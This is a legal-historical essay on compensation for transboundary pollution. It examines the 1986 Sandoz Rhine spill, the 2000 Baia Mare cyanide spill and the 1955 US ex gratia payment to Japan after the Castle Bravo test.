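Many accounts confuse the chemicals stored in the warehouse with those that reached the river, but most of the stock burned. Giger's inventory lists 1,246 tonnes in the warehouse, while WOZ and Swissinfo's *Chemical disaster still burns in Swiss memory* give 1,351 tonnes. Sandoz changed its stock lists several times after the fire, which may explain the difference.

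The German Federal Environment Agency's *Sandoz chemical spill 25 years on* reports that 1,350 tonnes were in the fire and that a little over 20 tonnes of pesticides entered the Rhine. Swissinfo's *River Rhine washes away traces of disaster* also gives about 20 tonnes for the river, and higher estimates go up to 30. The river therefore received about two per cent of what the warehouse held. Roughly nine tonnes more soaked into the ground beneath the warehouse. The American law professor Aaron Schwabach mistakenly says that all 1,351 tonnes entered the Rhine, and readers often get that figure from Schwabach (2000). The Argentine lawyer Magdalena García Elorrio makes a similar mistake in *La privatización de las reclamaciones internacionales por daño transfronterizo ambiental* (2012), which puts the discharge at more than 1,000 tonnes.

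The pollution was well measured because a monitoring station at Village-Neuf, just below Basel, was already sampling the river continuously. For nearly every pesticide, the load in the water was roughly proportional to the amount in the warehouse, which tied the pollution to Sandoz. The samples also contained atrazine, a weedkiller that Sandoz had not stored there. It came from another Basel company, Ciba-Geigy, which had begun draining contaminated waste water into a treatment plant a few days before the fire. Some people suspected Ciba-Geigy of using the disaster as cover. The sequence of events ruled this out, but the company had failed to report its own accident as the rules required. In court, such samples would have been valuable to both sides because they distinguished Sandoz's pollution from that of other companies.

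### The damage downstream

Eels died along 400 kilometres of the Rhine, from Schweizerhalle to the Loreley rock above Koblenz. Dead grayling and trout turned up almost as far downstream as Mainz. Beyond Bad Honnef, near Bonn, the effect on the small animals that fish eat was only faintly detectable, but biologists still found harm to worms and insect larvae in the Netherlands. *Transboundary Water Pollution in Private International Law* (Jung, 2025) reports that the authorities banned fishing in the contaminated areas for six months.

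Waterworks along the river partly shut down for more than 18 days. The Netherlands was hit harder than West Germany because several large Dutch cities depended on the Rhine for their drinking water, according to EBSCO's *Pesticide Poisons the Rhine River*. Giger concludes that the shutdown turned out to be unnecessary for water drawn through the river bank, since the pesticides would have broken down on the way to the wells. The waterworks could hardly have waited for this finding, but it means that part of the loss came from precaution, as with the spinach that West German farmers had ploughed in that spring.

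A West German professor told Time that the Rhine would be "dead for years to come" (*A Proud River Runs Red*). Giger found that animals had resettled the riverbed within months, enough that the damage was no longer obvious, while Jung writes that the ecosystem took several years to recover. Decades of pollution had already driven out most of the sensitive species, which is one reason the damage was not worse. That would have made the loss awkward to price. Sandoz could have argued that it owed only for the damage it added to an already damaged river, and the governments asking for money had done some of the earlier damage themselves.

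### The late warning

Switzerland took 24 hours to warn the countries downstream, according to García Elorrio. The Federal Environment Agency complains that the Swiss and German authorities exchanged no information, although the fire was next to the border. The Dutch government received official notice only shortly before the pollution arrived, according to EBSCO. The water took about a week to flow from Basel to the Dutch border, so this notice must have come days after the fire.

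The Basel authorities had trouble warning even their own residents. Sirens sounded in the suburb of Muttenz just before four in the morning, but in the city only after five, and many of the city's sirens did not work. Police with loudspeakers told people to shut their windows. The all-clear came at six or seven, depending on the account. Remo Gysin, then the city's health minister, still thinks this was too early, because nobody could yet assess the danger. These failures look more like confusion than like Moscow's secrecy after Chernobyl, but a duty to warn applies in both cases.

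Ministers from the Rhine states met in Zurich on 12 November and again in Rotterdam on 19 December. By then they were dealing separately with who would pay for the damage and how to stop it from happening again. The settlement did not cover whether Switzerland had broken international law.

### The case against Switzerland

A claim would have rested mainly on the 1976 convention for the protection of the Rhine against chemical pollution. Article 7 required each party to take all the legislative and regulatory measures that would guarantee that listed substances were stored "in such a way that there is no danger of pollution". The lists included mercury and the organophosphorus compounds that made up most of the insecticides in the warehouse. Article 11 required a government that learned of a serious accident to inform without delay the river commission and the other parties likely to be affected.

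A converted machinery store beside the river held more than 1,200 tonnes of chemicals, with poor fire protection and nowhere to hold contaminated water. García Elorrio reports the conclusion that Switzerland had not ensured the essential safeguards and had breached both articles. She adds that it broke the general duty to prevent transboundary harm.

Swiss law later provided further evidence by showing that a basin for firefighting water was feasible. An ordinance on major accidents, in force from April 1991, required such basins, which people came to call "Sandoz basins", and closed what Giger calls gaps in the storage rules. A government that tightens its rules after an accident does not admit that the old ones were unlawful, and it shouldn't be taken to, because governments would then have a reason to leave bad rules alone.

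Switzerland could have argued that Article 7 required it to make proper rules, not to cover its neighbours' losses from every fire. Read literally, "no danger" comes close to strict liability, which governments at the time were resisting for themselves. Under the customary no-harm rule, Switzerland owed only due diligence, and the packing method that started the fire was standard. An argument that the disaster was unforeseeable would have been weak. According to Swissinfo, nobody in Switzerland had thought such a disaster possible, but the disasters at Seveso in Italy and Bhopal in India had already shown what a chemical plant could do to the people around it.

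The late warning was the easier of the two breaches to prove, but it had probably caused little of the damage. A prompt warning would have given the waterworks and the lock-keepers more time, but it could not have saved the eels, so compensation for the delay would have been modest. The missing basin would have supported a much larger claim. If Swiss law had required one large enough to hold the firefighting water, most of the pollution would have stayed on the site, and a tribunal could have attributed nearly the whole loss to the lack of one. To win on that point, however, the claimants had to show that Switzerland should have required such a basin before 1986.

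On balance, this was a reasonable claim, and stronger than any that governments could have made over Chernobyl, because it was based on treaty obligations that Switzerland had accepted.

### The arbitration that nobody started

Article 15 of the convention allowed any party to take a dispute over its interpretation or application to arbitration if negotiation failed. Each side would name one arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. If Switzerland had refused to name anyone, the president of the European Court of Human Rights could have made the missing appointments. The deadlines in the convention add up to about eight months, so a tribunal could have been sitting by the autumn of 1987 even without Swiss cooperation. The absence of claims against Switzerland therefore cannot be explained by the lack of a court, which is a large part of why nobody claimed against the Soviet Union.

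France, West Germany and the Netherlands used only the first half of Article 15, negotiation. They wanted fast compensation from Sandoz, and García Elorrio reports that the governments agreed on this and on a procedure. Victims could submit claims directly to the company or to their own governments, which would send them to Switzerland to pass on to Sandoz. The company and its private insurer were to pay.

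Once that was settled, the governments had little left to recover from Switzerland. Compensation between states covers losses, so a government could not claim for a fisherman whom Sandoz had already paid in full. The governments could still have asked a tribunal to declare that Switzerland had broken the convention, but the ruling would have brought in no money, and seeking it would have antagonised a neighbour that was helping to get their people paid.

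At least two of these states also had their own reasons to avoid a ruling. West Germany had a very large chemical industry on the same river. France had the Alsace potash mines, whose waste accounted for 44 per cent of the Rhine's chloride pollution, according to García Elorrio. A strict ruling on what a state owes its downstream neighbours would have been inconvenient for both governments. The Netherlands, at the bottom of the river, had much less to fear from such a ruling, but it did not go to arbitration either. As with Austria after Chernobyl, fear of a precedent cannot be the whole explanation. A simpler reason for the Dutch was that the company was willing to pay.

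They also knew from the salt dispute that the alternatives could go badly. Dutch growers whose land suffered from salty Rhine water had sued the potash company in Rotterdam in the mid-1970s. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled that victims could sue either where the polluter had acted or where the damage occurred. The Rotterdam court then applied the Trail smelter principle to a company, and held that it must compensate the growers. The governments, however, shared the cost of the measures they agreed on. Under a protocol that the Permanent Court of Arbitration later summarised in a dispute over the accounts, the Netherlands, which received the salt, bore 34 per cent of that cost, and France, where the mines were, bore only 30 per cent. After the Sandoz fire, by contrast, the company was offering to pay.

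### What Sandoz paid

Claimants filed about 1,100 claims, many of them through government agencies in the affected countries, which collected the claims and passed them on. Switzerland acted as go-between for the foreign governments, the victims, Sandoz and its insurer, and said it wanted an equitable outcome. This was in its own interest, because nobody would bring a claim against Switzerland that Sandoz had already paid.

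The governments also negotiated their own compensation agreements with Sandoz. They did this mainly through the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine, which the river's states had set up long before the fire, and partly through meetings of environment ministers.

Sources differ on how much Sandoz paid in total. García Elorrio gives more than DM 36 million, or about CHF 30 million at the exchange rates of the time, while Swissinfo gives CHF 43 million. The lower figure may be an earlier count. Both totals cover payments in Switzerland, France, West Germany and the Netherlands, and neither is broken down by country. Swissinfo converts its CHF 43 million into $49 million "at the time", which cannot be right, because a franc was then worth well under a dollar. CHF 43 million was nearer $30 million.

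CHF 43 million divided among 1,100 claims is about CHF 39,000 each. That is plausible for a season's lost fishing or a small firm's costs, although a few very large payments to public bodies could have raised the average. By October 1986, West Germany alone had paid out or set aside more than ten times as much for damage from Chernobyl as García Elorrio's total for the Sandoz spill. The Sandoz bill was small enough for a large chemical company and its insurer to pay without much difficulty.

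Settling got the Sandoz claimants paid sooner, but it left no reasoned ruling for later claimants to use. The Trail arbitrators had explained which losses they accepted, which they refused and why, so later claimants could learn from the decision even where they disliked it. If a waterworks shuts its intake after a future spill and later finds that the closure was unnecessary, it cannot cite the Rhine settlement as authority that such costs are recoverable.

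The settlement dealt with harm to the river separately. Ordinary liability law compensates people for what they have lost, and nobody owns the wild eels in the Rhine. Jung lists compensation for purely ecological damage among the specific problems that such cases still pose. In 1987 Sandoz paid CHF 10 million into a fund for research on the Rhine's ecosystem, in addition to the compensation. The fund was useful to scientists, but nobody had based its size on the value of the dead fish, and the payment left open what a polluter owes for harm to nature.

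### Paying without a judgment

No court held Sandoz liable to the foreign victims, and the settlement did not require the company to admit liability. García Elorrio explains the payments by the polluter-pays principle, which assigns the cost of pollution to whoever caused it. The principle can apply without a finding of fault, which makes it attractive to a company that wants to settle.

Julio Barboza of the International Law Commission held that Switzerland had contributed to the compensation alongside Sandoz. García Elorrio calls this a minority view and replies that any such contribution was ex gratia and that Sandoz remained the party responsible for the damage.

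A company can pay while conceding very little. The American firm 3M discharged PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, from its plant at Zwijndrecht in Belgium into the Scheldt, which flows into the Netherlands. Here too the affected state turned to the company across the border when the Dutch infrastructure ministry formally held 3M liable in 2023. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the ministry, announcing payments to affected Dutch businesses, described them as a gesture of "goodwill" and not as formal compensation. The ministry did not disclose the amounts or the recipients.

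Criminal law did no more than civil law to establish who was at fault at Schweizerhalle. According to Swissinfo, prosecutors charged only two firefighters, for the pollution their work had caused. Nobody held Sandoz's management accountable. This was strange, because the firefighters had used so much water only to keep the fire away from the phosgene, and the company had given them nowhere to contain that water. Switzerland later made companies criminally liable for offences that cannot be attributed to any individual because the company is badly organised. Jung cites the fire as one reason for the change.

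### Why this route worked on the Rhine

Sandoz had a good deal to gain from settling early. Everyone knew within hours that it was responsible, and within weeks the river samples had largely confirmed it. The company was rich, insured and based a few miles from the scene. It also had to go on doing business in Basel, where thousands of people had spent the night behind closed windows and crowds had demonstrated on the bridges. According to Schwabach's *From Schweizerhalle to Baia Mare*, Hans Winkler, a Sandoz director, let protesters pelt him with dead fish at a public appearance.

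The damage also had limits. The poison moved down one river and became weaker as it went. Unlike the caesium in the Welsh hills, it left no contamination that would keep producing claims for decades, so an insurer could estimate the final bill. Claims are much harder to settle while the loss is still growing, because neither side knows what it is giving up.

Victims could also have sued if Sandoz had refused to pay. Jung gives the example of a French fisherman who loses six months' income. Under today's rules he can sue in Basel, where the company is based, or at home in Mulhouse, where he suffered the damage. If he sues in Basel, he can choose between Swiss and French liability rules. In 1986 he would have had less choice of court, because Switzerland was outside the European convention on which the potash ruling was based, and the agreement that now links Swiss and EU courts did not yet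 exist. He could still have sued Sandoz in Basel. Unlike the farmers who tried to sue the Soviet Union, he would not have faced state immunity, and he could have enforced a Swiss judgment against a Swiss company.

Lastly, the governments already had a forum for dealing with the spill. France, West Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland had worked together in the Rhine commission under a 1963 agreement, and the European Economic Community had joined in 1976. The commission's measuring programme included the Village-Neuf station. The governments' officials knew one another and would have to keep negotiating about salt, sewage and heavy metals whatever happened over Sandoz. This probably made an adversarial claim less attractive and a quick settlement easier to arrange.

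If any one of these conditions had been missing, the outcome could have been quite different. The company's ability to pay mattered most. If Sandoz had been insolvent, the governments would have had to choose between claiming compensation from Switzerland and leaving their own people to bear the loss.

### Reform without a ruling

One drawback of the CHF 43 million settlement was that no tribunal ever ruled that Switzerland had broken a treaty, though it very possibly had. García Elorrio sees this as part of a wider habit of treating a state's failure to act as less serious than a wrongful act, so that careless supervision goes unpunished. Schwabach, more harshly, wrote in 2000 that "never again" had turned out to mean "not for a while". He argues that the legal regime protecting the Rhine in 1986 existed on paper but neither prevented the accident nor reduced its effects.

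The best reply is that the river became much cleaner. In 1987 the Rhine states adopted the Rhine Action Programme, which aimed to prevent accidents, cut everyday pollution and bring back the salmon. Over the following two decades about €60 billion went into new water treatment plants, according to Swissinfo, and the amount of pollutants in the river fell by half. Some of those plants would surely have been built without the fire, so the whole sum should not be attributed to it. The fire is more closely connected to the drop in accidental pollution of the Rhine, which the Federal Environment Agency in 2011 put at more than 99 per cent.

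The reforms also addressed the failures of that night. Seven main warning centres between Basel and Arnhem now pass an alarm downstream, and a computer model predicts when the pollution will arrive. The number of reports fell from almost 60 a year in the late 1980s to about 15. Since 1993 Switzerland and the German state of Baden-Württemberg have jointly run a station below Basel that regularly tests for about 240 substances. In early 2006 it picked up signs of a spill of 4.5 tonnes of toxic dimethylaniline that the company responsible had not noticed. Swiss authorities brought about 200 firms under the 1991 ordinance, which makes them assess their own accident risks.

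Martin Forter, a geographer who has long studied Basel's chemical waste, told Swiss television in 2016 that most of the clean-up targets had not been met. He added that much of the dangerous production had moved to India and China, where accidents like the one at Schweizerhalle now happen on a larger scale. Some of the Rhine's improvement may therefore have come from moving the risk elsewhere.

An arbitral award probably would not have achieved more for the Rhine. The Netherlands might have won a declaration and some money, but an award could not have produced treatment plants. Switzerland also had strong reasons to act without one, because the smoke had drifted over its third-largest city and its voters were angry. A source state faces much less of that pressure when its own citizens escape the damage.

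The lack of a ruling mattered more for other rivers, because the Rhine programme protected only the Rhine. A tribunal ruling on what a state must do about chemical stores near a shared river would have bound only the parties, but governments and lawyers elsewhere could have relied on its reasoning. The Federal Environment Agency noted in 2011 that not all other river basins had matched the Rhine's progress, and that early warning systems in parts of the former Soviet Union were rudimentary or absent. The Danube basin was still badly exposed in January 2000, when cyanide from a Romanian gold mine flowed into Hungary.

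## The Baia Mare cyanide spill, 2000: a claim against a company that could not pay

Near Baia Mare, a mining town in north-western Romania, a company called Aurul extracted gold from the waste of older mines. It dissolved the gold with cyanide, let the solids settle in a pond behind a dam, and pumped the water back to the plant for reuse. The system was designed so that no water left the site. Esmeralda Exploration, a small company from Perth, Australia, owned half of Aurul, and the Romanian government owned 45 per cent, according to Synovitz (2000), in *Romania*.

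The plant had been running for about eight months when rain and melting snow overfilled the pond on 30 January 2000. A United Nations team visited a few weeks later. Its report, UNEP/OCHA's *Cyanide Spill at Baia Mare Romania* (2000), says the water ran over the dam and washed away a stretch about 25 metres long and 2.5 metres deep. About 100,000 cubic metres of water escaped. It contained 50 to 100 tonnes of cyanide, according to edie's *UNEP says Baia Mare suffers on-going cyanide & heavy metal contamination*. The figure of 100,000 tonnes of cyanide in some reports is roughly the weight of the water, not of the cyanide.

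Esmeralda blamed the spill on the worst weather in 25 years. That December, a European Union task force instead blamed unsuitable dam design and poor monitoring, and called the weather severe but not exceptional, according to WISE Uranium Project's *The Aurul S.A. tailings dam failure (Baia Mare, Romania)* (2001).

### The damage in Hungary and Serbia

The cyanide flowed down the Lăpuș into the Someș, crossed into Hungary and entered the Tisza. By 11 February it had reached Hungary's border with Yugoslavia, now its border with Serbia. It then flowed down the Danube to the Black Sea, and the UN team found evidence of it at the Danube's mouth.

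A monitoring station at Szolnok, in central Hungary, measured more than 700 times the usual amount of cyanide, according to Schwabach. The Tisza supplied drinking water to two million Hungarians, and 15,000 people worked in fishing on the river. Hungary estimated that it lost about 1,200 tons of fish, Al Bawaba's *Official* (2000) reported that October.

The concentration was much lower by the time the water reached Serbia. Yugoslav authorities first measured 0.13 milligrams per litre at the border, just above the level a local professor considered safe. They banned fishing and the use of river water, and shut down water-processing plants on the Danube. Serbia's environment minister, Branislav Blažić, thought the Tisza would need 10 to 15 years to recover.

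Romania warned its neighbours much faster than the Soviet Union had in 1986. The company reported the accident to the local environment agency at 11 p.m. on 30 January, and the downstream governments heard the next day. Hungary later complained about poor communication, but the warning gave it little basis for a claim.

A second accident would have complicated any claim. On 10 March, about 20,000 tonnes of sludge containing heavy metals escaped from another Romanian mine, at Baia Borșa, and flowed into the Tisza. Cyanide breaks down fairly quickly, but metals can stay in a riverbed for decades. Anyone claiming for the long-term contamination would have had to distinguish Aurul's metals from those released at Baia Borșa and by the region's many older mines.

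### Hungary's demands

Hungary said from the start that it would seek compensation. In mid-February its foreign ministry spokesman, Gábor Horváth, said it would claim from whoever proved responsible. He named Romania and Esmeralda as targets but ruled out Australia, because the Australian state had no share in the mine. According to *Přeshraniční znečištění v případu úniku kyanidu z těžebního provozu v Baia Mare* (Hlušičková and Vícha, 2023), Hungary was then planning three lawsuits, against Aurul, Esmeralda and Romania.

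Romania said it would not compensate any country. On 18 March the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, met his Romanian counterpart and told journalists that those who had caused the damage must pay. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported in *Hungarian premier wants "deeds, not words" on Tisza River pollution* (2000) that he also said legal advisers would soon decide whether to claim compensation from the Romanian government.

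Two weeks later the environment ministers met in Budapest to sign an agreement on preventing such accidents. Hungary's minister, Pál Pepó, said that the Romanian state could not avoid responsibility. Romania's minister, Romică Tomescu, replied that under Romanian law the polluter pays, and that no bilateral agreement made the state responsible. RFE/RL's *Hungary, neighbours agree on environmental cooperation* (2000) reported the exchange.

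The first formal claim, in July 2000, was against Esmeralda. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Tisza claim* gives the amount as A$181.7 million, or about US$110 million at that spring's exchange rate. WISE Uranium Project gives $179 million, probably also in Australian dollars. By then Esmeralda was insolvent. The Australian Stock Exchange had suspended trading in its shares on 10 February, at 20 Australian cents, and the company had gone into voluntary administration in March. Hlušičková and Vícha write that it did this because it feared the Hungarian claims.

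That left Aurul, which had resumed work in June 2000 with the Romanian government's approval. In March 2001 a law firm acting for Hungary gave Aurul 15 days to pay 29 billion forints, about $100 million, and to install safety equipment, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian government demands compensation from "Aurul"*. Aurul refused to settle, and on 27 April Hungary sued it in Budapest for 28.59 billion forints, about $102 million. RFE/RL's *Hungary files suite for cyanide leakage* (2001) reports that the money was for damage to tourism and the ecosystem, and for restoring the poisoned stretches of river.

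The hearing opened on 4 December 2001. Hungary also asked the court to ban Aurul from any activity that could harm the environment until the company had suitable technology (Than, 2001, *Hungary claims $100 millon over cyanide river spill*, Reuters).

Aurul then went bankrupt, and its successor, Transgold, replaced it in the lawsuit. Transgold also went bankrupt before the case ended, and the court discontinued the proceedings. This account of how the case ended comes from Hlušičková and Vícha, who cite no court record for it and mention no ruling on liability. The suit ended without an award of damages, and Hungary seems to have collected nothing.

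Private citizens, small businesses, and local authorities that had lost revenue from tourism also filed claims against the same insolvent companies. These claims were much smaller, totaling $3.6 million according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *TISZA claims filed*.

### Why there was no money

Aurul could not have paid a claim of this size from its own resources. The project's construction budget was $28.2 million, less than a third of what Hungary claimed. At full capacity, it might have produced 50,000 ounces of gold and 250,000 ounces of silver a year, worth roughly $15 million at 2000 prices. The claim therefore equaled nearly seven years of sales, before deducting wages, cyanide and debt payments, and the project was expected to last only 10 to 12 years.

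A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. Esmeralda's chairman, Brett Montgomery, relied on this when he said the site belonged to Aurul. Hungary could have tried to show that Esmeralda was itself at fault, for instance over the design of the dam, but Esmeralda had no more money than Aurul. Montgomery also said Aurul had "extensive insurance", but there is no sign that an insurer paid Hungary.

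Unlike Sandoz, which was rich, insured and tied to Basel, Esmeralda had little besides its half of a damaged plant on another continent. Closing the company cost its owners only what they had invested, a small fraction of the cost of the damage. They therefore had less reason than Sandoz to prevent an accident or to settle after one.

Unlike the company, Romania could not go out of business. It was poor, but a state can pay $100 million over several years if it has to.

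### The claim Hungary could have made against Romania

The Romanian state's 45 per cent share in the company would not by itself have made Romania responsible for the spill. International law does not automatically treat a state-owned company's conduct as the state's own, and Romania held only a minority of the shares. Hungary's better argument was that Romanian officials had licensed the plant and supervised it badly.

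The Romanian authorities had issued Aurul's plant an environmental permit in 1993, a construction permit in 1997 and an operating permit in 1999. The UN team found that officials had wrongly classified the plant as a "regular" risk. The environment agency in Baia Mare had twice confirmed leaks from Aurul's pipes but had seen no harm to the rivers. After the spill, Romania's deputy environment minister, Virgil Diaconu, said that the government had sent the plant repeated written warnings in the past year. He meant this as a defence, but it also showed that the government knew of a problem and let the plant keep operating.

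Hungary also had treaties to rely on. In *The Tisza Cyanide Disaster and International Law*, Schwabach (2000) discusses a United Nations convention on shared rivers and lakes and another convention on the Danube. Both required Romania to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent pollution that would affect its neighbours, and the Danube convention listed ore processing as a hazardous activity. Schwabach concludes that Romania breached both conventions.

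Romania could reasonably reply that "all appropriate measures" is a duty of care, and that its own investigations had attributed the spill to unforeseeable circumstances. Schwabach himself argues that the country lacked the means to police foreign investors, which would have lowered the standard of care it had to meet. But even a poor country could have foreseen that a pond with no outlet needs room for winter rain and snow, and Schwabach thinks higher and better dams would have cost relatively little.

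Hungary also had somewhere to bring a claim against Romania. Under the Danube convention, either government in a dispute could insist on arbitration if they had not settled it within 12 months and had not both accepted the International Court of Justice, so Hungary could have started a case at about the time it sued Aurul. Yugoslavia was in a weaker position because it belonged to neither convention. Blažić threatened to sue the mine's owners, but Romania's other deputy environment minister, Anton Vlad, dismissed talk of The Hague as "just propaganda". Romania did not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction until 2015.

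### Why Hungary sued only the companies

Hungary does not appear to have given a public reason for dropping the claim against Romania. In April 2000, its environment minister still insisted that Romania was responsible. By October, János Gönczy, the government commissioner in charge of the clean-up, spoke only of suing Aurul, probably in a Hungarian court.

Hungarian officials said they wanted Romania to prevent further accidents. In March Orbán hoped that international pressure would make Romania sign an environmental agreement, RFE/RL reported. Gönczy wanted dangerous sites in Romania closed or made safe, and by October the two governments had agreed to identify such sites and had a plan to modernise them. Hungary needed Romania's cooperation for this. Tomescu had admitted in March that another 41 mining sites were dangerous, and a lawsuit might have made his government less open about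 them.

The explanations that mention the European Union came from commentators. In February 2000 Abby Innes of the London School of Economics predicted that leaders in both countries would want to avoid tension, and that Hungary would want to look responsible because it hoped to join the EU. Times Higher Education's *Romanian waste spill* (2000) reported her prediction within three weeks of the accident, when Hungary was still planning to sue Romania. The prediction fits what happened later, but it is not evidence of what ministers were thinking. Than noted in December 2001 that both countries were negotiating EU membership, and that Hungary had finished its talks on environmental policy while Romania had not. She did not connect this with the choice of defendant.

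Fear of setting a precedent is a poor explanation for why Hungary did not claim against Romania. Nearly all of Hungary's river water comes from abroad, so it would have benefited from a ruling that upstream states must pay for bad supervision. Hungary was also willing to use international courts. It had recently litigated against Slovakia over a Danube dam project at the International Court of Justice, which gave judgment in 1997.

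Convenience was probably a large part of why Hungary first pursued Aurul rather than Romania. It could sue the company in its own courts, without Romania's consent and without accusing a neighbouring government. But convenience does not explain why Hungary still made no claim against Romania once the companies had failed and could not pay. By then the spill was years old, and the two countries were EU partners or soon would be. Hungary most likely held back to preserve good relations, though no Hungarian document confirms this.

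### What the human rights court found

A court did eventually examine Romania's conduct, in a case brought by a Romanian, Vasile Tătar, who lived in Baia Mare and believed that the plant's cyanide had given his son Paul asthma. After the spill, the government issued new permits that let the company keep storing chemicals behind the same dam. Tătar asked the authorities to withdraw the company's licence and take action against its managers, but they dismissed his complaints, according to the Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania*.

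The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 27 January 2009, almost nine years after the spill, that Romania had violated the right to respect for private and family life. The authorities had not properly assessed the plant's risks before allowing it to operate, and they had not given local people the information they needed to judge the danger. They had also let the plant keep operating after the accident. The court held that scientific uncertainty did not excuse a government from taking effective and proportionate measures.

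The Tătars won on the law but received no damages. They had not proved that cyanide made Paul's asthma worse, and the Court awarded them only their costs, a little over €6,000.

The findings would have been very useful to Hungary in an arbitration as evidence that Romania had not exercised due diligence, but they came too late. The case also covered only Romania's obligations to people living beside the plant, not to a fisherman in Szolnok. Hungary would have found it easier than the Tătars did to prove causation, at least for the fish, because they died as the cyanide moved down the river past a series of measuring stations.

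### What later European rules would change

The EU's Mining Waste Directive of 2006 would have made the accident less likely and less severe. It limits the cyanide in the waste that a plant sends to its pond, and since 2018 the limit for every site has been 10 parts per million. Aurul's waste contained about 120 parts per million of free cyanide alone. An operator must also provide a financial guarantee before it starts depositing waste. After the spill, Senator Andrew Bartlett had called for a similar measure in Australia, compulsory bonds for mining companies working abroad. But the European guarantee covers only the operator's obligations under its permit and the restoration of land that the waste site has affected, so it does not compensate fishermen and hotels in a neighbouring country.

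The Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 makes operators of listed dangerous activities, which now include managing mining waste, strictly liable for restoring damaged waters and protected wildlife. An affected member state can try to recover what it has spent on restoration. The directive does not cover private losses, such as a fisherman's income, and it tells governments to encourage insurance but does not require operators to buy it. The directive would have made it easier for Hungary to prove its case against Aurul, but Hungary went unpaid because the company did not have the money.

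A later disaster in Hungary showed that a company could still have too little money to pay for the damage it caused, even when everything happened within one country. In October 2010, when both directives were in force, a reservoir at the alumina company MAL collapsed at Ajka and released about a million cubic metres of caustic red sludge, which killed ten people. The authorities fined MAL 135 billion forints, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Court finds ten guilty in red sludge spill case*. That was nearly five times what Hungary had claimed from Aurul. Euronews' *Hungarian court acquits managers over deadly alumina reservoir spill* (2016) reported that the damage cost more than €100 million, and that the state took over MAL, which ended up in liquidation.

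A protocol that European governments adopted in Kyiv in 2003, partly because of Baia Mare, is the agreement that came closest to dealing with this. It would make operators strictly liable for industrial accidents that pollute shared waters, let victims in other countries sue for their own losses, and require operators to carry insurance or other financial security. Twenty-four countries signed it, but only Hungary has ratified it, and it has never entered into force.

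## Payments made without admitting liability

Hungary sued companies that could not pay and never claimed against Romania, which had the means to. In other disputes, a government has paid ex gratia (Latin for "out of grace") for damage to another country's people, although nobody had established that it was liable. The best documented example is the $2 million that the United States gave Japan in January 1955 for the effects of American hydrogen bomb tests. Cables between Tokyo and Washington, now public, show how the two governments settled on the sum and the wording.

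### The Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Van Dyke, its planners had miscalculated the size of the explosion and the wind direction. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* (Lucky Dragon), which was fishing outside the announced danger area. Van Dyke gives the boat a crew of 27, but the American embassy's cables from that spring refer to 23 patients, and Japanese accounts also give 23. All 23 went into hospital. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died on 23 September, and the next day the embassy delivered a letter of condolence with a cheque for one million yen, about $2,800. In the letter, reproduced in a cable from the Department of State (1954), the embassy called the money a token of sympathy.

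Most of the financial loss came from fish. Japanese inspectors tested tuna at the ports and made crews dump contaminated catches, and prices fell. On 28 May the Japanese Foreign Office gave the embassy an estimate of the total damage, 2,546,387,640 yen or $7,073,299. This was a working-level estimate, not a formal interstate claim, though later accounts call it Japan's demand. The breakdown in a Department of State (1954) cable includes $326,684 for the Lucky Dragon, which covered a year's medical treatment for the crew and the value of the ship, and $118,525 for 32 other boats. *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident*, a memorandum to the secretary of state (Drumright, 1954), attributes only about $800,000 of the total to direct damage. The rest was for lost profits, depressed prices and government spending.

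The Foreign Office also gave a legal reason for payment, holding the United States responsible because it had failed to set an adequate danger area and take sufficient precautions. Japan was therefore alleging a lack of due diligence and did not need to argue for strict liability.

The Americans had already come to favour a lump-sum settlement. In April a Japanese contact suggested that the US government pay one sum for the Japanese government to distribute, so that the affair might soon be forgotten. Allison (1954), the American ambassador in Tokyo, liked the idea because a lump sum "would avoid precedent for indirect damages to fishing industry", which he feared could expose the United States to continuing claims in Japan and elsewhere. The US government agreed that an ex gratia lump sum was the most favourable form of payment, but it would not discuss large amounts without more facts and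 had doubts about the crew's good faith.

### How $7 million became $2 million

The embassy first offered $150,000. After the Japanese estimate arrived, Allison asked for authority to offer up to $1 million. Drumright reported that Allison considered the problem "primarily political and not legal".

Japan's foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, told the Americans that his fellow ministers now thought the higher figure, $7 million, unreasonable. They accepted that the United States could not be expected to compensate crews who had put to sea after hearing what had happened to the Lucky Dragon. But the agriculture minister insisted on about $833,000 for boats that were already at sea and had no warning. Adding that to the direct damage gives roughly $1.7 million, not far below the final sum.

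In October Okazaki met American officials in Washington. McClurkin's record of the conversation, in *Bikini Compensation*, shows that little of the discussion concerned the size of the damage. Okazaki had once thought $1 million would be enough, but Kuboyama had since died, and fishermen were still throwing away radioactive tuna. He now said that a settlement of $1 million would bring down Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida's government, that $1.5 million might be enough, and that $2 million certainly would be. Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state, thought $2 million might be too high. He wanted to be fair without setting unfortunate precedents, and he warned that anything over $1 million might require a debate in Congress. Yoshida's government fell in December for other reasons, and on 29 December a committee of senior officials in Washington approved the full $2 million.

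By then the two sides had spent most of a month on the wording. The American draft described the money as an "act of grace" and set aside the question of legal liability. A senior Foreign Office official, Nakagawa, told the embassy that his ministry considered the United States legally liable but did not want to press the point. He asked the Americans to delete the phrase, and when they refused, he asked whether they could at least drop half of it. Allison reported that the embassy considered the wording essential.

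Japan gave way before the end of the month, but its Foreign Office wanted to replace "act of grace" with "ex gratia". In Japanese, "act of grace" implied that the Americans were superior, while "ex gratia" could be left untranslated. Allison advised Washington to accept the change because Japan had conceded the substance.

### What Japan gave up

The governments exchanged notes on 4 January 1955, ten months after the explosion. The texts are in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Compensation to the Japanese Government* (1955). The United States expressed "sincere regret" and offered the $2 million ex gratia, "without reference to the question of legal liability". Both governments left that question open in these notes, although accounts often say that the United States denied liability.

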